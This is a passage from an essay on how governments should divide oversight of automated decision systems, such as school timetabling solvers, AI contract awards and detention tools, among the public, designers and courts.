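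Livermore partly accepts this. His example is Albania, which announced that an AI system would choose the winners of public contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year, to prevent corruption. He thinks automation may be defensible there, but adds that officials sometimes steer contracts to newly established communities to bring them into political life, and that software may not be able to distinguish this from nepotism. The public can't distinguish them either unless the official has to give a reason. Requiring officials to publish written reasons would preserve useful discretion while making it riskier to use discretion corruptly.

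Resistance can also come from outside the office. After Australian assessors lost their override, the Senate, the Ombudsman and providers opposed the change. Their opposition was slower than a caseworker's refusal would have been and had not restored the override a year later, but it was public, so voters could see who was on each side. A caseworker who quietly ignores a harsh rule helps one client but leaves the rule in place for everyone else.

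### Dividing the work

Many of these arguments support dividing the responsibility. The public, through elected bodies or a representative panel, would choose the objective and decide who holds a veto. Designers would build both into the system, and courts would correct errors. San Francisco came close to this: state law set the limit, district officials chose among the schedules that met it, and the solver did the calculations. This arrangement is more promising than leaving everything to one group, but it can fail wherever one group hands over to another.

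Asking the public to set the aims at the outset assumes that people already know what they want. Georgia Tech's *Optimization Meets Participation*, the abstract of a talk on drawing school zones, observes that planners usually ask for people's preferences before showing them any feasible map, which limits their influence on the outcome. Boston parents discovered what they cared about when they saw the timetable. The public therefore has to be involved at least twice, once to set the aims and again after seeing a draft, and the designers have to be willing to start over.

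Aims also change when someone turns them into numbers. Suppose a public panel tells a district to share the burden of early starts fairly between two neighbourhoods, only one of which can have the early start in any year. An early start costs families in the first neighbourhood $50 a month in extra childcare and families in the second $300. Equal turns would mean alternating years, while equal cost would mean giving the first neighbourhood the early start in six years out of seven. A program based on either reading would carry out the panel's instruction, so a designer who chose one without asking would be making the panel's most important decision for it.

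Vetoes are just as hard to assign. If every school could refuse a change to its own start time, Boston's plan would have needed the consent of about 105 schools. Even if each school had a 99% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of all agreeing would be only about 35%. At 90%, it would be about one in 60,000. Giving everyone a veto over a connected system in effect keeps the current one, including its bad start times for other people's children. A limit such as Wu's is more workable because it protects every school from a large change without letting any school block all change.

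An approved system can later change in ways the public did not approve. A panel that accepted the original detention tool, for example, would have been approving a tool that could recommend release. To catch such changes, an agency could run a sample of old cases through each new version and ask for fresh approval if more than, say, 1% of the results change. The threshold would also need approval, and a 1% limit can hide a much larger change for a small group. If 10,000 cases include 100 from people with a rare disease, a new version could reverse the results in all 100 without exceeding the limit.

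Courts can fix only some of these failures. They are slow and mostly limited to correcting unlawful decisions, and a legislature can make a harsh formula lawful. People could object to Boston's timetable without showing that it broke the law.

The division of work is weakest for people the public does not want to protect. Migrants in detention cannot vote, people accused of benefit fraud are rarely popular, and a representative panel might well decide neither group should have a veto. Deliberation could change some minds, particularly if the panel hears from these groups, but it cannot guarantee them a fair hearing. Their protection has to come from rights that a majority cannot easily remove, and from judges and officials who are willing to enforce those rights even when doing so is slow, expensive and unpopular.
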